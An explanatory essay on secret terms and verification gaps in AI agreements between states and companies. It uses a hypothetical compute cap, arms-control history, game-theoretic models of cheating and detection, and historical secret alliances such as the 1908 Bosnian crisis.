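# Secret terms and verification gaps in AI agreements between states and between companies

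## What are secret terms and verification gaps?

States and AI companies make agreements about artificial intelligence, and propose many more. In some they promise to limit what they develop, and in others they share computing power or let outsiders test their systems. A secret term is a commitment, definition, payment or exception that is part of such an agreement but hidden from another party, from outsiders, or from the parties' own public. A verification gap is a way to break an agreement that the other parties would probably miss, or notice too late, using the checks they agreed to. Diplomats and arms inspectors dealt with both long before large AI models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

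A hypothetical example shows how a secret term and a verification gap can combine. Three AI developers, A, B and C, sign a public agreement that none of them will use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a single model. A and B then agree in a private letter that each may use up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that it uses only internally. C does not know about the letter. None of the three may inspect another's data centres. Every quarter, each sends the other two a signed statement that it has kept to the cap.

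The letter is the secret term. The verification gap is that a run above the cap can go undetected, because a signed statement looks the same whether it is true or false. Either can exist without the other. If A and B burned the letter, A could still train over the cap unnoticed. If C's inspectors could enter the data centres, the letter would still exist, though it probably wouldn't stay secret for long, because they would soon find a run three times the cap.

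The letter also makes it hard to say who has broken the agreement. Suppose A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. B has read the letter and considers this allowed. C never agreed to the exception and sees a violation of the only text it has. A has in fact violated its agreement with C, and this counts as defection because C is still keeping the agreement.

### What the cap counts

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between them. During a training run, the chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The run begins with pre-training, which gives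 the model its basic abilities and is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Further training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The finished weights are stored in a file that developers guard closely, because anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the run.

"Compute" means both the chips and the work they do, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, such as the cap in the example. If A has 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they do 10¹⁹ a second and reach the cap after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Reaching three times the cap would take most of a year on the same chips, or the same 116 days on 60,000 chips.

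So C could not tell from a count of A's chips whether A has kept its word. C would also have to know how long the chips ran and what they were running. The chips don't have to be in one place, either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and in this example four such sites would be enough to reach the cap.

### Who does not know

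A and B keep their letter secret from C, which is also a party to the agreement. C consented to a different deal from the one in effect, and it made its plans around a cap that binds only C.

All three could instead have signed the letter and kept it from everyone else. Each party would then know exactly what the others had promised, and the people misjudging the situation would be outsiders such as rival developers, regulators and other states. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union published a non-aggression pact but hid the protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Such secrecy can be far milder. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, revealed safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic after they had been active for several weeks. During those weeks outsiders did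 not know that the cooperation existed, whereas in 1939 they knew of the pact but were misled about its contents.

Governments also hide terms from their own legislature and public. After their 1960 security treaty, the United States and Japan made arrangements for American forces to move and store nuclear weapons in Japan, although Japan's declared policy was to have none there. The Japanese government released the papers in 2010. In such a case, the foreign partner knows the terms, but the people who could have voted them down do not. Roughly the same thing happens in a company when a chief executive signs a side letter without telling the board.

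Confidential talks do not create a secret term if the negotiators publish everything they agreed. The UN Charter encourages states to publish their agreements. Members must register their treaties, and a party cannot invoke an unregistered one before a UN body. There is no general register of this kind for agreements between companies.

### Vague terms and trade secrets

Some disputes that look like secrecy come from loose drafting. The agreement in the example caps the operations used "to train a single model". Suppose C pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and feedback. C is 40 per cent over the cap if both stages count, but under it if only pre-training does. If nobody has settled which stages count, the term is ambiguous, and C and its partners can disagree in good faith. If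 A and B have settled it in their letter and C has not seen the answer, the definition is a secret term.

Ambiguity alone causes many problems. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article on arms control verification, Ifft attributes many compliance disputes to differing readings of the text, changes in technology or new developments. He adds that a treaty written in more than one language always carries this risk. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) includes clear definitions of all terms in an effective verification regime, along with rules for inspections.

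Ordinary commercial confidentiality protects facts about a business, such as a chip design or a training method, rather than promises made to others. Arms control has long allowed such secrets. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes "managed access", where a treaty lets the inspected party shield sensitive areas and equipment, from concealment, where a party illegally hides relevant evidence. Arms control also allows some state secrets. Ifft notes that when a country declares chemical weapons to the international body in charge of banning them, its identity may be kept hidden, although the duty to declare is public.

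The definition of a secret term also covers payments that the parties keep from outsiders, which most business contracts include. Such a payment matters here when it changes what a party is likely to do, as it would if A were paying B to stay under the cap.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the party complies. Ifft observes that people often use "verification" for both, and UNIDIR's definition covers both. The distinction matters because different people may do the two jobs. In the bilateral nuclear treaties that Ifft describes, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Governments decided whether a violation had occurred, drawing on everything else they knew.

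States can also monitor one another without permission, using satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known as national technical means. UNIDIR notes that satellites miss underground sites, small activities inside large building complexes, and forbidden work mixed with legal work. An over-cap training run in an ordinary data centre resembles all three to some degree. Companies are worse placed than states because they have no intelligence services and must rely on what their partners show them, what they can buy and what leaks.

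Imperfect checks can still be useful. Suppose C had a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing an over-cap run. If the months are independent, C's chance of noticing A's four-month run, called the detection probability, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. UNIDIR argues that even partial coverage deters, because a violator can never be certain of staying hidden. But it also says detection should come early enough for the other parties to respond, and by month five A would already have the weights.

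Enforcement comes after the judgement. As UNIDIR says, a verification system cannot replace it. Between states, enforcement can mean political pressure, sanctions or force. In the example, C could go to court if the agreement is a binding contract. Otherwise, its simplest sanction is to drop the cap as well.

How strongly C should react depends on what A did. A run that ends two per cent over the cap because an engineer miscounted is non-compliance, but hardly anyone would treat it like a deliberate run at three times the cap. Treaty law has a similar threshold. Ifft cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a "material breach" as an unsanctioned repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose.

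### Breaking an agreement and leaving it

A covert violation is possible only with a verification gap. A could also ignore the cap openly, which is still defection but lets C respond at once. The worst case for C is breakout, in which A defects and gains a decisive advantage before the others can react.

If the text has a withdrawal clause, A can also give notice, wait for the notice period to end and then train whatever it likes. This is lawful, although C may end up no better off. Ifft describes a similar distinction in nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits only the nuclear explosion itself. Preparing for one is lawful, which the United States wanted partly so that a state could be ready to withdraw and then test quickly. By the same logic, A could install 60,000 chips while the cap is in force and break no rule until a training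 run passes 10²⁶.

### Three kinds of AI agreement

In an agreement to limit AI development, the parties promise to restrict some part of their work. A compute cap is the easiest limit to write down. Scher and Thiergart use one as a test case, while granting that the size of a training run is only a rough measure of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, instead called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he was proposing that regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, with an exemption for safety work. He meant these as laws, but companies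 or states could promise one another the same things.

A breach might then be an over-cap run, the release of a model that should have waited, or a research team quietly using the new model on day ten. The last would happen entirely inside the company, on machines that are running anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse limits unless they can trust that others accept them too. A delay that a developer imposes on itself is not an agreement in this sense. Anthropic put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks in late 2026, but Diario TI reports that Amodei presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

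In a compute-sharing agreement, one party lets another use its chips, usually for money and on conditions about how many, for how long and for what work. The supplier can break the agreement by holding back promised capacity, and the user can break it by training something it agreed not to train or by letting a third company log in. Because the chips' owner and user are different organisations, these deals can also undermine a limit set in another agreement. If A keeps 20,000 chips at home and rents 40,000 more under a contract that C has never seen, it can reach three times the cap in 116 days, and inspectors who visit only A's own buildings will see nothing wrong. The supplier may not know what A is doing either. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what a customer's chips are computing from outside signs such as power use, at least if the customer is a state determined to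 hide it.

An agreement on access for testing lets an outside body examine a model, usually before release (pre-deployment testing). The developer promises to provide a particular model with enough access and time to study it, and the tester promises to protect what it learns. The developer can cheat by providing a less dangerous version than the one it plans to release. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the tester has the right model among the main difficulties. The tester can cheat by leaking or copying what it was given access to.

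Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. In September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire, by the end of the year, an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is easy to check that a company has hired an auditor but hard to check that the auditor sees its strongest internal model, because doing so would mean opening up the systems the company most wants to protect.

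Access that is good enough to prove compliance may also weaken the inspected party by revealing its secrets. Inspectors call this the transparency–security trade-off. American and Soviet negotiators found one way to avoid it in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to UNIDIR, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type of missile inside, at a resolution that revealed nothing sensitive about the design.

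## Why would a party break an agreement it benefits from?

A party can gain from an agreement and gain still more by breaking it. In the earlier example, A, B and C would each rather have everyone respect the training cap than have everyone ignore it. But A would like it best if B and C respected the cap while A trained a bigger model. The same goes for B and C, and if all three train bigger models, they get the outcome they signed the agreement to avoid.

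Game theorists call this problem the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation around 1950, are usually credited with discovering it. The simplest version has two players, A and C. Suppose each earns 3 a month if both keep to the cap and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other nothing. A earns more by cheating whatever C does, getting 5 instead of 3 if C complies and 1 instead of 0 if C cheats. C faces the same choice. If they play once and care only about their own payoffs, both cheat and earn 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

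### How repetition helps

Parties to an agreement usually deal with each other for longer than a month. Suppose C keeps to the cap until it catches A cheating, and then ignores the cap for good. If A cheats for a month, it gains an extra 2 now but loses 2 in every later month, when it will earn 1 instead of 3. Economists describe how much A cares about the future with a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next month is worth δ to A today. All the later losses together are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 2 whenever δ is at least 1/2. So a moderately patient A complies out of self-interest.

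The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the mathematician John Nash had already noticed this in his comments on Flood's draft report. He also pointed out that impatience and a constant risk of the game ending are mathematically equivalent. A δ of 0.9 can therefore describe a company that cares little about next year, or one that sees a one-in-ten chance each month that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons.

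The argument fails if the end date is known. If both developers know that the cap expires in June, neither has anything to lose by cheating in June. Since both will cheat in June anyway, neither gains anything by complying in May, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People do not always behave this way. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not cheat in every round.

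The more a party can gain by cheating, the more patient it must be to comply. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a version where the lone cheat earns 10 instead of 5. A would then gain an extra 7 by cheating, so it complies only if δ is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

Extra parties also make cooperation harder. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues studied how companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission. In their simplest case, two firms can do this if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, three firms need 2/3, and n firms need 1 − 1/n. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose and more customers to win by undercutting the rest. By the same logic, a firm with a fifth of the market and one large rival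 needs a δ of 0.8, so the smaller firm is more likely to cheat. However, Ivaldi and colleagues warn that unequal shares usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality.

All of this assumes that C notices cheating at once. If C notices it in any given month only with probability τ (tau), A's expected loss shrinks to 2τδ/(1 − δ), and A complies only if τ is at least (1 − δ)/δ. For a δ of 0.9, that is about 0.11, so C's one-in-ten chance of noticing an over-cap run, from the earlier example, would be slightly too low. For a δ of 0.99, about one in a hundred would be enough. Very patient parties can therefore sustain an agreement despite poor monitoring, at least when each month of cheating brings only a small gain.

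C must also be willing to carry out its threat. Ivaldi and colleagues make this a separate condition, because a party may not carry out a punishment that hurts itself. C's threat to drop the cap meets the condition, since C would rather train freely than be the only one holding back. Even then, the theory does not guarantee cooperation. It is also stable for everyone to cheat, because cheating is the sensible response for a party that expects everyone else to cheat.

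### When a deal can survive without inspections

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats is rewarded immediately, and the quality of monitoring is fixed. In an arms race, however, a secret programme may take years to succeed, and states can decide how much to show each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a model that includes both features.

In their model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as disputed territory. One state could arm itself, and the other can only watch and respond. Each period goes as follows:

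1. The watching state either offers a split or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
2. The arming state decides whether to let monitors in, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, the arming state decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda).
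4. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out, because the state wants to use its new strength to demand a better split. If it fails, the watching state learns of the attempt with probability τ, the detection probability.

Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is attractive enough that a state will do it whenever there is no deal. The state watching it then either tolerates the arming or responds with conflict. Under a deal, the first state promises not to arm and gets a more generous split in return. If the watching state catches it cheating, both go back to how things were without a deal.

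The model needs three more quantities, each covering all future periods. W is what the arming state can expect once it has armed successfully. V is what it can expect under punishment, after the deal has collapsed. S is the surplus, meaning how much more the two states have between them with a deal than without one, because they avoid the costs of arming and conflict. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

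δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The state pays k now, and with probability λ it will be better off by W − V next period. The left-hand side is what it risks. If the investment succeeds, the deal ends. If it fails, the deal ends only if the watching state notices, which happens with probability τ. One attempt therefore ends the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), and the cheat then loses its share of the surplus.

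The formula uses the whole surplus, S, because that is the most the watching state can offer. It would rather have no deal than give up more. If the whole surplus is too little to keep the other side honest, no split will work.

### A worked example

Suppose each period is a quarter of a year, with δ = 0.9, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 6. For λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.44. The risk is 1.8 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.44 when τ is about 0.16. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ, with everything else fixed, gives the following.

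| Chance per quarter that cheating succeeds (λ) | Average time to success | Detection probability the deal needs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 quarters | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 quarters | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 5 quarters | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 quarters | 0.78 |
| 0.35 | 2.9 quarters | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 quarters | Even certain detection fails |

If cheating would take a decade on average to succeed, the agreement needs little monitoring, because the benefits of keeping it outweigh such a distant gain. If cheating has more than about a 35% chance of succeeding each quarter, even monitoring that detects every attempt can't deter it, because the signal arrives a quarter after the attempt begins, and by then the cheater has too often succeeded.

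More frequent checks help with this. Suppose the 0.5 chance of success per quarter is spread evenly over three months, which makes it about 0.21 a month, and the cost and discounting are spread the same way. If the watching state can check and retaliate every month, it can deter cheating by detecting only about half of all failed attempts, whereas even a perfect quarterly check would not be enough. In the earlier example, A, B and C exchange statements once a quarter, so they would have this problem even if every statement were true.

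One weakness of the table is that it holds W − V at 6 while λ changes. In the full model, V rises with λ because a state that can arm quickly also does well without a deal, so it has less to gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however fast the state could arm and however slowly its rival would respond. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see the arming begin and respond as it would have without a deal. The deal would therefore leave the rival no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

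That argument assumes periods too short for much arming to succeed within one, which is hardly true when λ is 0.5. It also assumes that keeping the deal does not weaken the watching state. But if C has cancelled its chip orders because of the cap, A would get further ahead by cheating than in an open race, and C would need months to catch up. The fixed values in the table are probably the better approximation for such an agreement.

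Most AI agreements would also have more than one potential cheater. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. To stay honest, each side needs a share of the surplus equal to its temptation divided by the chance that an attempt ends the deal, and the two shares together can't exceed δS. If S stays at 2 and both sides have a λ of 0.1, the required detection probability rises from 0.16 with one potential cheater to 0.43 with two. At a λ of 0.3, the deal requires a detection probability of 0.78 with one potential cheater and is impossible with two.

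The inequality also explains why some limits are easier to agree on than others. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian, which raises τ. They also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb matters far less to a rival that has a hundred, so W − V is smaller. An AI cap set well below what developers already do might likewise be harder to keep than a looser one, because a single secret run above it would give the cheater a bigger lead.

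### Why an honest party might refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that the transparency–security trade-off may lead a state to refuse inspections even when it intends to comply and better monitoring would make a deal possible. Inspectors may find out where a military base is weak, recruit informants or collect targets for an air strike. In the model, allowing inspections makes violations more likely to be detected, but it also improves the watching state's prospects in a conflict and may worsen the inspected state's.

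A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition. The inspecting state must prefer the deal to using what it has learned to attack or to compete in an arms race. The inspected state must still prefer the deal to throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. The deal has to satisfy both states from the same total value, which is 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

This can fail. With λ = 0.3 and k = 0.1 again, suppose the inspected state can expect 8 if it arms successfully and 2 if the deal collapses first. If it expelled the inspectors and started arming, it could expect about 3.7 on average after subtracting the cost k. A deal has to leave it at least that much, so the other side can get at most 6.3. Suppose also that any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would tell the inspecting state enough to gain 7 from a conflict. The inspecting state would then rather attack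 than accept 6.3. The inspected state can foresee this and refuses inspections, and without them the deal fails because cheating would be too easy to hide. No level of access satisfies both sides, although both would be better off with a deal.

A state that turns inspectors away may have nothing forbidden to hide. In the model, a state without a deal keeps inspectors out even though everyone knows it is arming, because it does not want to be weaker in a fight. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the period between the world wars and in the Cold War.

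The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what inspectors need to see. To check a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium used in bombs), they visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning this material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that is easy to disguise. The severity also depends on what else is kept at the sites. Inspections at a civilian plant in a country with a free press reveal little that outsiders could not learn anyway.

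By these standards a compute cap is a mixed case. Large data centres are few and hard to hide, but a training run that exceeds the cap looks much like a permitted one, and a developer's weights and training methods are on the machines an inspector would want to examine. For a company, the danger of inspection is losing its lead rather than being invaded. C might learn enough from inspecting A to build a better model within the cap, so A would have reason to refuse inspection even if it had never broken a rule.

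Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether the inspected side complies. This removes the trade-off only if both sides trust the inspector. The watching side may suspect that the inspector will keep quiet about a violation, while the inspected side may suspect that its rival has spies on the inspection team. Better national technical means, such as sharper satellites, would avoid this problem.

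### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state may miss cheating but never detects cheating that did not happen. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. The damage from a given rate depends on how the parties respond to an alarm.

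Suppose every party follows the rules, but the monitoring system has a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly accusing a given party, and a single accusation ends the agreement for good. If only one party is monitored, the chance that the agreement lasts three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48 per cent. If five parties are each monitored independently at that error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. The first false alarm then comes after about ten months on average, and the agreement has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting three years.

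*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. The firms in its model agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. Because the price also moves with demand, a low price may mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

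If the cartel sets these terms well, no firm ever cheats, because the risk of starting a price war outweighs the profit from cheating. Price wars still break out occasionally when demand is low, even though the firms can work out that nobody has cheated. If they excused a low price whenever they believed nobody had cheated, firms could safely overproduce and the cartel would collapse. Once a price war has started, no firm gains by being the only one to leave it, because it would be cutting its output while the others compete.

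Green and Porter argued that repeated price wars may be what keeps collusion going, although outside observers had taken them as a sign that firms were trying to collude and failing. Similarly, an agreement between AI developers that lapses for a few months and then resumes might be working better than it appears to be.

Their formula for a firm's profits also shows why temporary punishment helps. Let g be what a party gains from each month of cooperation, f the chance of a false alarm in a month, and T the number of months between an alarm and the return to cooperation. The agreement is then worth

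g / [1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)f]

more to that party than permanent competition would be. With a monthly δ of 0.99 and no false alarms, this comes to 100g. If false alarms occur 2 per cent of the time and punishment is permanent, it falls to about 34g. If punishment lasts six months, so that T is 7, it is about 90g. The parties keep most of the value of the agreement because each mistake now costs them half a year instead of everything. *Supergames*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about wars: if they can start by accident, players need a way to recover from them, and permanent retaliation is no longer the best strategy.

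A shorter punishment also deters less. In this example, a party that sets off an alarm loses about 33 months' worth of cooperation if punishment is permanent, but only about five if it lasts six months. Suppose real cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 2 to 50 per cent. The six-month punishment then deters a month of cheating only if the party would gain less than about 2.5 months' worth of cooperation from it, compared with 16 for the permanent punishment. Temporary punishment suits agreements where a month's cheating brings a modest advantage. It works poorly against breakout, because a party that has gained a decisive lead has little reason to fear six months of competition.

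The parties can also make cheating less tempting by asking less of each other. In related work that Green and Porter mention, the best arrangement for a cartel is to restrict output less than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times but need fewer and shorter price wars. Developers could similarly agree on a looser cap and a higher threshold for raising an alarm.

The firms in this model cannot tell who caused a low price, so they have to punish everyone. AI developers would have an advantage, because an alarm about a data centre points to a particular company and the others can investigate before they react. Suppose they act only when a second, independent check confirms the first, and each check has a 2 per cent false alarm rate. An honest party then faces a 0.04 per cent chance of a false accusation each month, and a group of five would go about 42 years on average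 before the first one. But they would also miss more real violations. If each check catches 80 per cent of violations, both will catch the same one only 64 per cent of the time. The second check also takes time, and if it takes a quarter, a cheat with a λ of 0.3 has a three-in-ten chance of finishing before anyone responds.

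## Do secret terms make conflict and breakdown more likely?

In the previous section's models, the parties know what they have agreed to and roughly how strong the others are. A secret term can make both assumptions false. If A and B have secretly pooled their chips, C will underestimate how far ahead they could get, and it may demand more than its bargaining position supports. The best statistical evidence on this problem comes from military alliances, because governments signed and hid many of them and historians later found the texts.

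### Why states hide an alliance

An alliance can deter only attackers who have heard of it. A secret ally can still send troops once a war has started, but by then it is too late to deter the attack.

In *The logic of secret alliances* (2025), Bils and Smith use a formal model to explain why some states keep their alliances secret. In the model, an alliance combines its members' forces, and a public alliance also gives other states information about whose side the members are on. A neighbour that thought a member was friendly may learn from the announcement that the member is a rival. When states are unsure enough about each other's loyalties, this information can harm the members more than the extra troops help them.

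Announcing an alliance can provoke an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its small neighbour is a rival. If it leaves the neighbour in peace, it will lose 4 through future trouble if the neighbour is a rival, and nothing if the neighbour is a friend. If it attacks, it will lose 2 if the neighbour is alone and 3 if the neighbour has an ally. With no alliance in sight, the large state expects to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from peace and 2 from war, so it does not attack. Then the neighbour announces an alliance with the large state's enemy. The large state is now certain that the neighbour is a rival, so it expects to lose 4 from peace and only 3 from war, and it attacks. If the neighbour had kept the alliance secret, it would have had peace, and an ally in case the large state attacked anyway.

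*Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders*, a blog essay on secret alliances, points out that this also requires some doubt about whether an attack is coming. Hiding the alliance gains little if the large state is going to attack anyway, and the neighbour hardly needs an ally if the large state almost certainly won't attack.

Bils and Smith use their model to explain why secret alliances, common before the First World War, had almost disappeared by the Cold War. With the world divided into two blocs, most states' loyalties were already known, so announcing an alliance revealed little. Nuclear weapons also made a powerful ally a much stronger deterrent. In the example, suppose the large state already knows that its neighbour is a rival, and the loss from attacking an allied state is 5 instead of 3. The large state will then attack a neighbour that seems to be alone, because 4 is more than 2, but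 not one that is openly allied, so hiding the alliance would now lead to an attack.

The possibility of secret pacts also affects states that have none. Bils and Smith find that this possibility weakens the deterrent value of public alliances. One plausible reason is that an attacker must suspect any state of having a hidden ally, so announcing an alliance changes the attacker's expectations less. Another is that the public ally may have made a different promise to another state. Germany, for example, was Austria-Hungary's ally when it signed a secret treaty with Russia in 1887, according to 1914-1918-online's *Alliances and Great Power relations in Europe, 1815-1871*.

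### How a hidden ally can cause a fight

Secrecy can make bargaining more dangerous, even if it protects the state that chooses it. States usually have reason to settle a dispute without fighting, since both then avoid the losses of a war. But to settle, they need to agree roughly on who would win. *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* describes how a secret alliance interferes with that agreement. The state with the hidden ally asks for more, and its opponent refuses because it sees no reason to give more.

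Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has a strength of 50, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its side's share of the total strength. The first also has a secret ally with a strength of 30, so it expects to win with a probability of 80/130, or about 62 per cent, while its opponent still thinks the odds are even. If a war would do 0.04 of damage to each state, the first will accept no less than about 0.58 of the territory and the second no less than 0.46. These minimums add up to about 1.04, which is more than the whole territory, so no division satisfies both states and they fight.

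If the alliance were public, the second state would put its chance of winning at 38 per cent and accept about 0.34. The two minimum demands would then add up to about 0.92, leaving room for a deal. The two states could also settle with the alliance hidden if war cost each of them 0.1, because both would rather give up some territory than fight. A misjudgement therefore leads to war only if it is larger than the combined cost of fighting.

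The first state could avoid the war by showing its opponent the treaty. But that would reveal whose side it is on, which it has a reason to hide in Bils and Smith's model.

This example also assumes that the opponent suspects nothing. If the opponent thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a hidden ally, it will put its own chance of winning at about 46 per cent instead of 50. The two sides' estimates then add up to 1.08 if the ally exists, compared with 1.12 without suspicion. If the ally does not exist, they add up to only 0.96. Suspicion can therefore protect a state that has no ally, by making a peaceful deal easier than it would be with full information.

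The text of the Triple Alliance between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy was secret, and Pribram (1920) recalls in *The Secret Treaties of Austria-Hungary* that "fantastic rumors" spread about it. Germany had promised in 1887 to support Italy in some wars against France that Italy itself might start, although statesmen described the alliance as purely defensive. Anyone who believed that description would have underestimated the danger, while the wilder rumours may have led others to overestimate it.

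### Hidden allies and the risk of a dispute

Bas and Schub tested the bargaining argument in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). For each pair of states in their historical data, they estimated the chance each side would have given itself of winning a war against the other, and added the two estimates. If both sides have the same information, the sum should be 1. A secret ally can push it above 1, which Bas and Schub call mutual optimism, because one side counts the ally's forces and the other doesn't.

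They found that disputes were more likely when the two sides were mutually optimistic. Even a small yearly difference would add up over time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mutual optimism raised a pair's risk of a dispute from 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one dispute in a decade would rise from 26 to 40 per cent. Disputes in the standard datasets include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

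The causation could run the other way, from war plans to secret treaties, because a state that already plans to attack has good reason to find a secret ally first. 1914-1918-online describes secret treaties between France and Sardinia, and between Italy and Prussia, as crucial preparation for the wars of 1859 and 1866.

Bas and Schub checked for this kind of selection and still concluded that mutual optimism causes conflict. Such a check sets apart the pacts that look like preparations for an attack and tests whether the others also precede more disputes. If they don't, the secrecy probably did little harm by itself. But no check on historical data can remove the problem entirely, because governments hide their war plans at least as carefully as their treaties.

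Bils and Smith's model suggests a subtler version of the same objection. States hide alliances when they are unsure who is on whose side, and this uncertainty could cause disputes even without an alliance. A comparison between pairs of states with and without a hidden ally would then overstate the effect of secrecy, because the uncertainty would have caused some of the disputes.

If the bargaining argument is right, a large misjudgement should be more dangerous than a small one, but this is hard to measure. Estimates of nineteenth-century military strength are crude, and it is easier to tell that a state had a hidden ally than how much that ally improved its odds. Historical data are therefore more reliable on whether hidden allies go together with more disputes than on how much the risk rises with the ally's strength.

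### The Bosnian crisis

Bas and Schub's case study is the Bosnian crisis of 1908. Austria-Hungary had governed Bosnia and Herzegovina for thirty years, although the two provinces still legally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. In September, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Alois Aehrenthal, met his Russian counterpart, Alexander Izvolsky, in Moravia. Aehrenthal wanted to annex the provinces, and Izvolsky wanted Russian warships to have passage through the Turkish Straits. They talked in private for hours and kept no minutes. Aehrenthal left believing that Russia had approved the annexation, while Izvolsky expected to hear more before anything happened.

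Austria-Hungary announced the annexation in early October. Serbia mobilised its army and demanded that Austria-Hungary reverse the annexation or pay compensation, while Russia demanded an international conference. The following year, Germany sent Russia an ultimatum. Russia was still weak after losing a war to Japan and had to abandon Serbia. The crisis ended without a war, but Austria-Hungary's relations with Serbia and Russia never recovered.

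Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary was hardly a secret by 1908, so ignorance of it probably does not explain why Russia stood firm. According to 1914-1918-online, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had published the two countries' 1879 treaty in the late 1880s to deter Russia, and the existence of the Triple Alliance had been public since 1883. Pribram, who worked from the Vienna archives, says that the 1879 treaty was the only one in his collection known before 1914, and that it was only partly known. Even so, Russia could have known in 1908 that Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack.

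Even from the full text of the treaty, Russia could not have known whether Germany would apply the promise to this case. In the 1880s, Bismarck had insisted that Germany would have to help only if Austria-Hungary had first cleared its actions with Berlin and Russia then attacked without provocation. The annexation surprised officials in Berlin, so on Bismarck's reading they might have stayed out of a war over it.

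The crisis therefore supports the general theory better than the specific claim about secret alliances. Russia held out while Germany's intentions were unclear and gave in once Germany had spelled them out. The meeting at the castle is a more convincing example of a secret deal going wrong. The two ministers disagreed about what they had promised each other, and because there was no written text, neither could prove his version.

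### How secrecy spreads

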